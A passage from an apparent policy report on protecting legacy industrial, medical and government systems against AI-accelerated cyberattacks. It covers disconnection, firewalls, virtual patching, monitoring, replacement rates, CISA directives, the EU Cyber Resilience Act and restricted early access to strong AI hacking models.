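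| Monitoring | Time to work unnoticed | Nobody is watching, or the response is slower than the attack |
| Manual operation | Power over the physical process | There are too few staff, or the process is too fast for people |

### Taking devices off the internet

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers switched refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets to defrost mode, which heats the cooling parts. Some units reached 50°C, according to IPinfo's *France's Supermarket Fridges Were Vulnerable Online for Months* (2026). Many of the controllers came from the Danish company Danfoss, which said that most of the affected ones were either older models that are no longer supported or newer models with outdated firmware.

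Censys, which scans the internet for connected devices, counted these controllers' web dashboards before and after the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *France* (2026) reports that the number in France fell 71% in three days, from 1,825 on 11 October to 537 on 14 October. Dashboards with and without the fixes disappeared at about the same rate. Patching would have raised the share with fixed software, so Censys concluded that owners had disconnected the controllers instead. In Qualys's 2025 data, by contrast, 68% of instances were still open a week after CISA listed the flaw. Disconnecting a device needs no new firmware, so it also works on models that will never get any.

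The supermarkets also had an unusually strong reason to hurry. Infosecurity Magazine gives the number outside France as 966 on 11 October, down from 1,166 three days earlier. But the worldwide total for 11 October was 2,991, which leaves 1,166 outside France, so the magazine probably reversed the dates and the number fell by about 17% after the attack. Owners outside France disconnected far fewer controllers than owners in France.

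These counts are approximate. IPinfo found only 1,331 dashboards in France five days before the attack, and Bitsight's *Supermarket refrigeration cyberattacks* (2026) warns that decoys set up by researchers inflate such figures. If some of the 537 remaining dashboards were decoys, owners disconnected more than 71% of the real ones. A second wave of attacks had come by 5 November, although exposure was declining, according to Lake's *European Refrigeration Controller Exposure* (2026). The response to one emergency may not carry over to other products. Geller's *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (2026) reported that published flaws and hacking campaigns had done little to reduce the amount of important infrastructure left online.

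Stores connected their fridges to provide the time-stamped temperature records and alarm that European law requires, and to let contractors do maintenance remotely, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*. France's cybersecurity agency advised stores to check their insurance terms before cutting off the data that contractors receive. A virtual private network (VPN), which admits only users who log in, can keep these functions working while hiding the dashboard from everyone else.

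An owner can also disconnect the known route to a system and miss another. During attacks on US water utilities in July 2026, CISA warned that attackers were reaching controllers through cellular modems that operators, vendors or installers had added, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*. These modems may not appear in inventories or routine scans.

### Isolation inside the network

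A device that is off the internet can still be attacked from an infected office computer. Isolation puts a firewall between groups of machines and allows only a few routes through it. Many plants make engineers log in to a jump host, a single computer that is allowed to contact the controllers.

The routes a firewall permits are its weak point. Of all the incidents Dragos has handled, 73% involved stolen credentials for a VPN or a jump host. A firewall cannot distinguish a thief with a valid password from the engineer who owns it. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, makes a stolen password less useful, as does switching on remote access only when somebody needs it.

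A data diode is stricter because it passes data in one direction only. A plant can send readings out, but nobody can send commands in through it. A supermarket could use one to send out its temperature records, but the contractor would then have to drive to the store to adjust a fridge.

### Virtual patching

Virtual patching blocks attack traffic at a firewall or similar device without fixing the flaw itself. How well it works depends on what the rule checks. For example, if a controller crashes when a message contains a name longer than 64 characters, a rule that blocks all such names will stop every variant of the attack, while a rule that blocks only the exact message in a published exploit will miss the same attack with different filler text.

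Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in the Java logging library Log4j, showed how quickly attackers can get around the weaker kind of firewall rule, which searches for known attack text. Attackers sent text containing the word "jndi", which made Log4j fetch and run code from their server. Early firewall rules searched for that word. But Log4j also evaluated nested expressions, so attackers split the word into fragments that the library reassembled. People worked out these variants within days, without the AI models available in 2026.

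AI makes trying variants much cheaper. If a rule blocks a share *b* of possible variants and an attacker tries *k* of them independently, then:

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − *b*^*k*

If a firewall rule blocks 99% of the variants of an attack and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. Real variants resemble one another, so the true figures are probably lower, and hundreds of blocked attempts should alert anyone who is monitoring the firewall. But an attacker with a copy of the same firewall could test variants in private.

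Nobody appears to have published a test of virtual patches for industrial or medical devices against AI-written exploit variants. The closest evidence comes from Booz Allen's mock factory, where AI models often got around the firewalls. Until someone runs such a test, owners should expect a rule that matches one exploit to last days or weeks. A rule that checks for the condition that triggers the flaw should last much longer, provided the firewall interprets each message exactly as the device does. Defenders can also use AI to generate exploit variants and test a rule against them before relying on it.

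A firewall also cannot inspect encrypted messages unless it can decrypt them. Owners who turn on TLS for newer substation equipment may have to give up inspection or let the firewall decrypt the traffic. A mistaken rule can also block a legitimate command and stop the plant, so some owners set the firewall only to raise alerts.

When attackers use ordinary commands, a rule has to limit what anyone can tell the system to do. According to a Le Monde report cited by Infosecurity Magazine, attackers changed freezer settings in one French supermarket from −22°C to 150°C, and a technician saw several settings change every second. A rule that refused any setting above 0°C, or more than a few changes a minute, would have stopped this, and defenders could have written it without knowing how the attackers got in. Defrosting is harder to block because freezers need it regularly, but a rule could keep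 them from all defrosting at the same time.

### Monitoring

Monitoring equipment copies the traffic on a network, compares it with normal activity and raises an alert when, for example, someone reprograms a controller at three in the morning. The alert helps only if staff act on it before the damage is done.

Most plants would get no alert. Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) estimates that fewer than 10% of operational technology networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. Any worldwide figure is necessarily rough, and Dragos sells such monitoring. The company found adequate monitoring in 46% of its own assessments, but those covered organisations that had paid for security advice. According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, 30% of the incidents Dragos handled in 2025 began with someone suspecting that something was wrong, and in most of those cases nobody had recorded the traffic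 needed to confirm an attack.

Monitoring can miss attackers who behave like staff. In 56% of Dragos's penetration tests, the testers used software already on the machines without triggering an alert. Dragos also found that 82% of organisations had no clear criteria for when an odd reading should lead to a security investigation. AI makes this worse by speeding up attacks. An intrusion in Booz Allen's test took minutes, and an owner who reviews alerts the next morning would learn of one that fast far too late.

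### Running by hand

If staff can open valves and start pumps by hand, attackers who control the computers do not fully control the process. Some water utilities fell back on manual operation in July 2026, when attackers locked operators out of internet-connected controllers by changing the passwords and network addresses. CISA counted more than 100 targets that month, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026), and said some utilities had to run manually for sustained periods. Minnesota officials said the attacks on more than 30 of the state's municipal systems did not affect the safety of drinking water.

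Manual operation reduced the harm but did not prevent it. Attacks elsewhere led to boil-water notices, and the FBI reported flooding and lost pressure, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). A town with two operators cannot staff every pumping station around the clock for weeks. To resume normal operation, it needs a clean backup of each controller's program, which CISA advised utilities to keep.

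Staff also have to know that they need to take over. In related attacks on US infrastructure, hackers altered operators' displays and disabled alarms. A Claroty researcher showed that an attacker could turn off the cooling in a Danfoss system while the system reported normal temperatures. A thermometer not connected to the controller would reveal the problem. But nobody can cool a freezer by hand, or open a circuit breaker as fast as a protective relay. Hospitals can go back to paper records, but deaths among patients already admitted rose during ransomware attacks.

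### How slowly replacement works

Suppose a new rule requires every unit sold to be secure, and owners replace 5% of the installed base each year. If they choose units regardless of age, the share of old units left after *t* years is 0.95^*t*, which falls to half after about 14 years. If they always replace the oldest units, half are gone after 10 years and all after 20. Replacing old units takes longer under a rule like section 524B, because manufacturers can keep selling medical devices that the regulator has already cleared.

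| Share of old units still in use | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners replace 5% a year, at random | 77% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| Owners replace 5% a year, oldest first | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% at random, with old designs on sale for 5 more years | 100% | 77% | 46% | 28% |
| Owners replace 10% a year, at random | 59% | 35% | 12% | 4% |

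Which machines an organisation replaces matters more than how quickly it replaces them. The organisation in the worked example has 100 machines, nine of which never get the fix. At a replacement rate of 5% a year, it could remove all nine within two years by replacing them first. If it chose machines at random, about eight of the nine would remain after two years.

### Legacy systems in government

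Governments have been about as slow to modernise systems that their own auditors singled out. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, named the ten federal systems most in need of modernisation. Together they cost about $337 million a year to run, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023). By February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three of the ten, a rate of about 6% a year.

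GAO published a new list in July 2025, choosing 11 systems from 69 that agencies had nominated. According to GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*, the 11 systems were 23 to 60 years old, with a median of 41, and four had already been on the 2019 list. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security flaws. The Environmental Protection Agency cannot fix the flaws in its system without replacing it. Only three of the 11 had a complete modernisation plan, and the 60-year-old system, at the Department of Defense, had no plan.

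Large replacements often fail. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts to modernise its health records after 2001. It began a fourth in 2017 and paused it in 2023, after installing the new system at five medical centres that were unhappy with it. In air traffic control, none of the 17 most critical ageing systems had a completion date before 2030, and four had no date, according to Claims Journal's *GAO Study IDs Critical Risks in Aging U.S. Air Traffic Control Systems* (2024). Keeping an old system running may be reasonable, since a failed replacement is expensive and leaves the old system in use.

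British government departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and the government did not know how vulnerable they were to attack, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). About 64 of them, or 28%, had a red rating, meaning a high likelihood and impact of operational risks (Infosecurity Magazine, *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes*).

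Running old systems also uses money that could replace them. FutureScot's *Over 200 legacy systems identified in national audit* reports a UK government estimate that nearly half of its £4.7 billion IT spending in 2019 went to maintaining legacy systems. US agencies planned to spend 79% of their 2025 IT budgets, about $83 billion, on operating and maintaining existing systems. That figure includes modern systems, and GAO could not separate out the legacy share because agencies do not have to report which investments are legacy IT.

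### CISA's order on network-edge devices

On 5 February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which requires US civilian agencies to remove firewalls, routers and other edge devices that their vendors no longer support. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) warns that government-backed attackers use these devices to reach the modern, supported systems behind them, so replacing one old router can protect many other machines.

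The deadlines below come from The Hacker News' *CISA Orders Removal of Unsupported Edge Devices to Reduce Federal Network Risk* (2026) and Federal News Network's *CISA tells agencies to identify, upgrade unsupported edge devices* (2026).

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Move devices that still have support to a supported software version, unless this would harm a critical function |
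| May 2026 | Find the devices that are on CISA's list of unsupported products and report them |
| February 2027 | Remove the listed devices that are past support, and identify any others |
| August 2027 | Remove all other edge devices past support |
| February 2028 | Have a continuing process for finding devices before their support ends |

If agencies meet these dates, they will remove the whole group in 18 months, far faster than ordinary replacement. Edge devices suit such an order because they are standard products with supported successors, and swapping a firewall takes far less work than replacing a hospital scanner. CISA can act faster in urgent cases. In its 2025 emergency directive *Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco Devices*, CISA told agencies to disconnect certain unsupported Cisco devices during an attack campaign.

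Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that CISA allowed a year for the first removals so that agencies could complete their inventories and spread the purchases over more than one budget year. CISA does not fine agencies that miss a deadline, but it and the White House budget office track compliance, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* (2026).

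No public count of removed devices appears to exist yet. In October 2026, the council of federal security chiefs was running a sprint to find out how quickly agencies could deal with unsupported edge devices using their existing resources, according to ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (2026).

Progress on a related task suggests that some agencies will be late. They had until September 2024 to inventory their connected devices, such as building controls and laboratory equipment. Two years later, 15 of 22 had an inventory and only seven met every requirement, according to GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Ensure Agencies Secure Their Networked Devices* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) reports that one department's new tracking system found more than 160 devices that the old one had missed. NASA officials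 said that tools that actively probe a network can disrupt sensitive equipment.

### Rewriting old code with AI

If a program's source code is lost, engineers can still edit the compiled program. Microsoft appears to have done this in November 2017 to fix a flaw in Equation Editor, a part of Office that dated from 2000. ACROS Security compared the old and new files and found signs that someone had altered the program's instructions by hand. Microsoft removed the component two months later, after more flaws were found.

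AI makes it practical to recover the source instead. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, work that used to take volunteer teams years. The method suits AI because a computer can check the result. An AI agent writes source code, compiles it with the compiler the game's makers used, and compares the output with the original program. If the two match byte for byte, the reconstruction is correct. Otherwise, the agent tries again.

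The same check is only partly useful for a plant controller. Engineers first have to read the firmware out of the device and find the right compiler, which may be decades old. They can then confirm that they have recovered the existing program, but once they fix the flaw, the program no longer matches the original. For a small repair the check still helps, because everything outside the corrected part should be unchanged. If the owner moves the program to new hardware, none of it will match.

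Engineers would then have to compare how the old and new controllers behave, perhaps by feeding both the same recorded sensor readings and checking whether they give the same commands. This test is incomplete because in a real plant each command changes the next reading. If the new controller opens a valve a second later than the old one, the recording does not show how the pressure would have responded. Finding out requires an accurate simulator or the plant itself. Recordings also rarely contain the emergencies that matter most. Separately, the device may reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature.

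Translating old C code into Rust would address a whole class of memory flaws. C lets a program write past the end of a block of memory, which is how many exploits take control. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors and adds checks that stop the program when others occur. The program can still crash, which matters in a controller, but an attacker cannot easily use the error to take over.

Simple translation tools copy C's structure into sections marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its rules, which loses much of the benefit of moving to Rust. AI models can reorganise the code to avoid this, but the more they change, the more testing the result needs. Google's experience with Android suggests that a full translation may not be the best place to start. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because programmers wrote new code in safer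 languages, without rewriting most of the old code. This approach relied on Google continuing to fix the old code, which nobody does for a product past end of support.

Replacements are easier to check automatically when the old system is written in COBOL, a language from 1959 that still runs many payroll, tax and banking systems. Much of this software reads a file of transactions and writes a file of results, so engineers can run the old and new versions side by side and compare the results to the cent. Small errors are easy to introduce. COBOL stores money as exact decimal numbers, but a careless translation may use binary fractions, which cannot represent ten cents exactly. The comparison would catch this, but it has to include rare cases such as year-end processing.

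AI also helps people understand COBOL, which matters because few programmers still know it. Morgan Stanley built a tool that turns old code into plain-English descriptions for developers to work from. The bank said in 2025 that the tool had processed nine million lines of code and saved an estimated 280,000 hours of work. Reading the old code is only part of replacing a system, though, and no public case appears to show AI taking a replacement for a system like those on GAO's list all the way into service.

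### What AI cannot speed up

Once the software is ready, someone still has to buy equipment, obtain certification, shut down the process, travel to each site and install the new system. Suppose a replacement takes 36 months, with 12 spent writing and testing software and 24 on everything else. If AI does the software work ten times as fast, the project takes about 25 months, or 30% less. It would still take 24 months if the software work took no time.

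If project length limits replacement, that saving could raise the replacement rate from 5% of the installed base a year to about 7%, and half the old units would be gone after about nine years instead of 14. If budgets are the limit, the gain depends on how much AI cuts the cost of each project. An agency that spends most of its IT money on maintenance may finish its one replacement sooner and then wait for the next year's budget before starting another.

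## Incentives, deadlines and early access for defenders

How much owners spend on patching, shielding and replacing systems depends largely on how much they expect to lose by waiting. Trailing-edge organisations have expected to lose little, often with good reason.

### Why neglect has been affordable

Murphy and Stone (August 2025) observe that there have always been far more vulnerable organisations than people able to attack them. An attack needed skilled people at most stages, from choosing a target to finding a way through an unfamiliar network. Legal software jobs competed for those people, and police sometimes caught the ones who chose crime. Most organisations with poor security therefore escaped serious attack, and a year without one gave managers no reason to raise the next year's budget. In a UK survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks,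 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

Organizations usually spend more on security only after an attack. Years before its 2017 breach, Equifax audited its own patching, found eight deficiencies and set dates for correcting them. The audit's recommendations included automated patching tools and an accurate inventory, but the company did not carry them out. After the breach it paid at least $380 million in compensation, rebuilt its security division and lost its chief executive and two other senior managers.

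Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove much of the protection that came from a shortage of attackers. With AI, one person can supervise more attacks, and people without technical training can attempt them. Investigators also lose some of the clues they use to identify attackers, such as reused code and working hours, so fewer attackers need to fear arrest. Even prompt patching may not be enough, because a fix often gives attackers a hint of similar flaws nearby. Days after Microsoft patched its SharePoint file-sharing software in 2025, attackers working for the Chinese state were exploiting a related flaw that had no fix.

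A simple formula shows why cheaper attacks matter to small organisations. An attacker who wants money has a reason to attack when:

*p* × (*V* − *k*) > *c*

Here *c* is the cost of an attempt, *p* the chance that the victim pays, *V* the payment and *k* the cost of collecting it, including negotiation and money laundering. Suppose a small firm would pay $20,000, one attempt in 50 leads to a payment, and collecting costs $5,000. An attempt is then worth $300 on average. Several days of a specialist's time cost more than that, so attacking the firm would lose money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the AI Security Institute's network test cost $168, and at that price an attack would be profitable on average.

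### Objections to the trailing-edge argument

AI may lower *c* much more than *k*, because someone still has to persuade the victim to pay and then move the money without getting caught. In the example, a clinic that could pay only $4,000 would not be worth attacking for money even if the attack itself cost nothing. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers and collected between $140,000 and $250,000, or roughly 60 cents to $1.10 per computer. But AI may eventually make negotiation cheaper too. And a government or activist group that wants disruption does not need a victim who can pay.

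Another objection is that attackers hold back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone reply that attackers often misjudge the consequences. The group behind the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, later said it had not meant to cause shortages. Restraint also becomes harder to maintain as more people become able to attack.

Defence is getting easier as well. AI can help to review code, keep inventories and spot intruders, and a firm without security staff can move its email and accounts to a cloud provider that installs fixes itself. Murphy and Stone accept that cloud software gets fixes faster than copies that customers run themselves. Moving to the cloud shifts a system from group (b), where the owner's staff install fixes, to group (a), where the maker does. This may be the best solution for a firm that mostly uses office software. It helps a factory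 or a hospital department much less, because they can't move pump controllers or scanners to the cloud.

Relying on a vendor can also delay a fix. Web companies upgraded quickly after Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was discovered in 2014. But owners of industrial controllers and firewalls that contained the library had to wait weeks for new firmware, and some never got it because the maker had gone out of business.

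Waiting to invest until attacks increase is risky because many organisations would then be looking for the same scarce specialists. Murphy and Stone predict a surge in attacks but do not measure one, and VulnCheck's counts of exploited flaws had shown little sign of it by June 2026. Murphy and Stone's case for investing early therefore depends on how long improvements take. Equifax, for example, had two years to act on its audit and still missed several of the main goals.

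### Who pays for a slow fix

A system's owner pays for testing and installing a fix and for the downtime, but other people often bear much of the loss from an attack. Equifax's $380 million settlement fund was about $2.57 for each of the 148 million people whose data the attackers took. The Colonial Pipeline attack set off panic buying of petrol across the southern United States, which affected drivers the company was not responsible for.

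Suppose a better patching programme costs $50,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious breach from 3% to 1%. If a breach would cost the owner $1 million, the programme prevents an average of $20,000 a year in losses to the owner, so a rational owner would turn it down. If the breach would also cost customers and the public $4 million, the programme prevents $100,000 a year in total losses and is worth buying. If AI tripled the risk, to 9% without the programme and 3% with it, the programme would prevent $60,000 a year in losses to the owner alone, who should then buy it. But the owner cannot directly see that the risk has tripled until similar firms start to suffer breaches.

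Vendors also have reasons to delay. Fixing an old product costs money without bringing any in, and ending support may persuade customers to buy the new model. Customers can't reward vendors and owners for acting quickly if they can't tell who has. A patient, for example, cannot tell whether a hospital has patched its scanners. Governments can require faster fixes, but this imposes visible costs now to prevent attacks that may never come.

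Murphy and Stone recommend that governments set minimum security standards in law and let people sue companies that fail to meet those standards and then lose their data. They also want subsidised security audits for small organisations, which may not know they could be sued. The right to sue would improve security least at utilities, since an attack that stops a pumping station may expose no personal data. Murphy and Stone hope that companies protecting their data will also improve the rest of their security.

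### BOD 26-04

A government can also set deadlines for installing fixes. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive issued on 10 June, binds US federal civilian agencies but not national security systems. It replaces the 2021 directive behind the KEV catalog and an older one on internet-facing systems. One reason CISA gives for the change is that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a fix and an attack.

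The deadline for each flaw on each machine depends on four criteria:

- Exposure: outsiders can reach the machine over a public network.
- Known exploitation: the flaw is in the KEV catalog.
- Automation: an attacker can reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting the flaw.
- Control: the exploit gives the attacker total control and not just partial control.

*How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the deadline for each of the 16 combinations. These deadlines reduce to the following rules.

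| Criteria met | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| Known exploitation, alone or with one other | 14 days |
| Exposure with either automation or control | 14 days |
| Exposure alone | 60 days |
| Automation, alone or with control | 60 days |
| Control alone, or none | Next major upgrade or rebuild |

When a flaw is in the catalog, gives an attacker total control and meets at least one other criterion, the agency must also check whether attackers have already broken in. Meeting three of the four criteria is enough for the three-day limit to apply, although some news reports described it as applying to flaws that meet all four. The limit is counted in calendar days, so a notice on a Friday can mean work over the weekend (Carpenter, 2026, *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*).

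Federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks (Federal News Network, *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities*, 2026). CISA expects agencies to find time for the urgent fixes by postponing others. It analysed one large agency and found that only 1% of instances needed a fix within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade (Nextgov, *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems*). That may still be a lot of work, since at that rate an agency with a million unfixed instances would have 10,000 to fix within three days. CISA has not published results for other agencies.

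An agency can get more time to fix some flaws by taking the affected machine off the internet. If a flaw is not in the KEV catalog but meets the other three criteria, the deadline is three days for a machine that outsiders can reach and 60 days for one that is off the internet. The directive thus gives agencies a reason to use at least this compensating control on systems that are slow to patch.

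CISA put internet-facing machines first because attackers already inside a network mostly use valid passwords and weak settings, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026). This could delay fixes for the kind of flaw that Xiao and colleagues tested in Windows, which lets an ordinary user take full control of a computer. On an office computer that outsiders cannot reach, such a flaw may meet only the control criterion. An agency could then leave it until the next major upgrade, although Mythos Preview could exploit several of the flaws in that test. The limit would drop to 14 days once CISA listed the flaw, but somebody would already have used it by then.

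The automation criterion will probably cover more flaws as AI improves. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence against it. If agencies made the same assumption, no fix could be left until the next upgrade, and the 60% of instances that CISA expected to postpone would have to be fixed within 60 days.

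### Readiness for 7 December 2026

Agencies had to update their policies by 7 August 2026 and must meet the deadlines from 7 December. Nobody appears to have published an audit or survey of how many are ready.

CISA was already setting three-day deadlines in October. On Friday 30 October it listed two flaws in Ivanti's remote-access equipment and ordered agencies to fix one by Monday and the other by 13 November, according to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026). Attackers had exploited both as zero-days, so an agency that met the deadlines might still have had an intruder, even if Ivanti's own checking tool found nothing. In its guidance, CISA tells agencies to copy a machine's memory before patching it, because restarting it destroys evidence, and to finish a report within 72 hours (Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates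 Based on Risk*).

Earlier that week CISA had given agencies from 26 to 29 October to fix two flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Other products also include PHP, so agencies had to find every copy and coordinate with contractors (MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*). Versions 8.1 and older no longer receive fixes, and moving to a newer version can break an old application, so three days was perhaps not enough to upgrade these systems. It was enough to disconnect them, and CISA advised taking them offline until owners could update them, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*.

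Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said the agency had chosen three days over one because agencies could meet that deadline. Beardsley, the former CISA official, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can, and expects three-day deadlines to be frequent (CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*). Qualys's survival curve supports his doubts, since most instances were still open a week after CISA listed the flaw. But most of the organisations in that data had no binding deadline, while federal agencies had been working to deadlines since 2021.

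Agencies may also lack the information to work out their deadlines. Under the directive, CISA will publish data on exploitation, automation and control for every CVE entry. But when the directive came out, only 45.8% of entries had this data, according to Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing data. Carpenter, who also works for a security vendor, found that few if any commercial scanners could apply the four criteria in June. Agencies also need a good inventory to tell which machines are exposed, and GAO found that many agencies lacked one for their connected devices.

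Patching deadlines are harder to apply to legacy systems. The law firm Wiley Rein's alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the directive's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance does not cover flaws with no patch. Agencies with special cases have to contact CISA. A deadline of "the next major upgrade" also has little effect on a system with no modernisation plan, such as the 60-year-old one at the top of GAO's list.

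Cloud providers face a clearer penalty than agencies do. FedRAMP had planned to make its new rules on flaws mandatory in June 2027 but brought the date forward to 7 December 2026. Providers that need more time can work under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which they lose their certification and their federal customers. Private companies outside these programmes do not have to meet the federal deadlines, but *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* (Rosanes, 2026) suggests that insurers may start using them as a benchmark. A factory that stops its machinery once a year could find them hard to meet.

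### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

BOD 26-04 binds owners, who cannot install a fix that the maker has not written. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, instead puts duties on the makers of most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including industrial controllers.

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to tell the authorities within 24 hours when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. These duties also apply to products already on the market.

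The main duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to fix flaws without delay and normally provide security updates for free. They must also keep a list of software components and, where appropriate, turn on automatic updates by default. The support period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. A five-year period would be hard to justify for controllers that usually last 15 years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

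The date applies to each unit sold, even if the design is old. Makers therefore cannot keep selling an insecure old model for years, whereas section 524B allows this for medical devices that the FDA has already cleared. But a controller that reached the market in November 2027 will be exempt from the update duties unless someone substantially modifies it, and it may run until the 2040s. The act also excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules. It does not require owners to install fixes, so its main effect will be to reduce the number of machines for which no fix exists.

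### Early access to strong models

An AI developer can try to help defenders by giving them a strong model before the public gets it, which researchers call differential access. If the model has modest hacking ability, the developer may release it openly and encourage defenders to use it. If the model is more dangerous, the developer can check users' identities and limit what each may do. It can restrict the most dangerous models to a few defenders.

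Anthropic followed this last approach in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to its partners in Project Glasswing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The US government also wants a head start. According to Nextgov, an executive order from June 2026 encourages developers to submit powerful models for a 30-day government review before release. That is shorter than the median of 43 days that organisations in Verizon's data took to completely fix a known exploited flaw.

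AI developers usually choose early-access partners whose work protects many others, such as makers of operating systems, because one partner's fix can reach millions of machines. They also need partners who can keep the model secure and use it well. The stronger the model, the fewer small utilities and hospitals will qualify, so the organisations in Murphy and Stone's argument are likely to get access last. A developer could instead let a trusted security firm run the model against a water utility's network and give the utility a list of weaknesses, though the utility would still need staff to act on it.

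Holding a model back has drawbacks for defenders too. Agarwal found the DCMTK and libIEC61850 flaws as an outsider, and for DCMTK he used ordinary subscriptions. If developers had reserved capable models for large companies, hospitals might have learned of those flaws later, or from an attack. Restrictions also do not stop a government from stealing a model or training its own.

### Months of lead and years of replacement

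Early access gives defenders an advantage only until attackers can use a comparable model. GPT-6 Astra had overtaken Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench test by December 2026, less than eight months after Glasswing began. Astra's safeguards block most requests for help with attacks, so criminals may have to wait for a comparable open-weight model. Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre put open-weight models four to six months behind the leading models.

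The table shows what owners could finish during such a lead if a fix came out on its first day. The second column uses Qualys's 2025 survival curve, and the third assumes owners replace 5% of old units a year at random.

| Length of the lead | Instances still without the fix | Old units still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 99% |
| 6 months | 13% | 97% |
| 12 months | 9% | 95% |

A six-month lead gives owners enough time to install a fix on most machines that will ever get one, but barely enough to begin replacing old units. Replacing half of those units would take about 27 such leads in a row. The second column is also optimistic, because it covers flaws that CISA had marked as urgent and counts time from when a fix exists. By November, open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If a maker takes three months of the lead to release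 a fix, owners have three months left to install it, and about 21% of instances will still be open when the lead ends.

Some protection for legacy systems can be put in place within a few months. Owners in France disconnected most of their exposed refrigeration controllers in three days, and adding a firewall rule takes far less time than installing a new scanner. A vendor with early access to a model could write a firewall rule for its unsupported products, use the model to test the rule against many variants of the exploit, and publish the corrected rule together with the patch for newer versions. Owners who will never receive the patch would then have a tested rule to install on the day the flaw became public.

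## What attacks up to late 2026 show

Most of the evidence on AI and attack speed comes from laboratories and simulated networks. Real attacks are harder to learn from, because victims rarely publish the details and attackers seldom leave their working files behind. In most of the well-documented cases up to December 2026, attackers either exploited a deployment gap with no sign that AI helped them, or used AI without relying on an unpatched flaw.

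### Ivanti's appliances, 2025

Ivanti underestimated a flaw that attackers later used against its remote-access equipment. The attack could use only a limited range of characters, so the company thought the flaw was a bug that might crash the appliance. It released the fix in an ordinary update on 11 February 2025, according to Rapid7's *Ivanti Connect Secure CVE-2025-22457 exploited in the wild* (2025). SecurityWeek reported that Mandiant believes the Chinese group behind the attacks learned from the update that the flaw was much more serious than Ivanti had thought. Ivanti acknowledged the attacks on 3 April, 51 days after the fix.

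Owners who had installed the February update by mid-March, when the first known attacks came, were protected without knowing it. Those who hadn't installed it had no reason to hurry. Attackers also broke into Pulse Connect Secure appliances, which were no longer supported.

The group had about a month between the fix and the first known attack, and there is no public sign that it used AI. An owner who installs every update within two or three weeks would have been safe. If a model had cut the work of developing the attack to a day, as in Anthropic's tests, that owner would have been exposed for most of those weeks, with no advisory to prompt faster action.

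### The Monterrey water utility, January 2026

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. One victim was Monterrey's water and drainage utility. The security company Gambit recovered much of the attacker's own material, so AI's role is unusually well documented. For Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, analysts examined more than 350 of the recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

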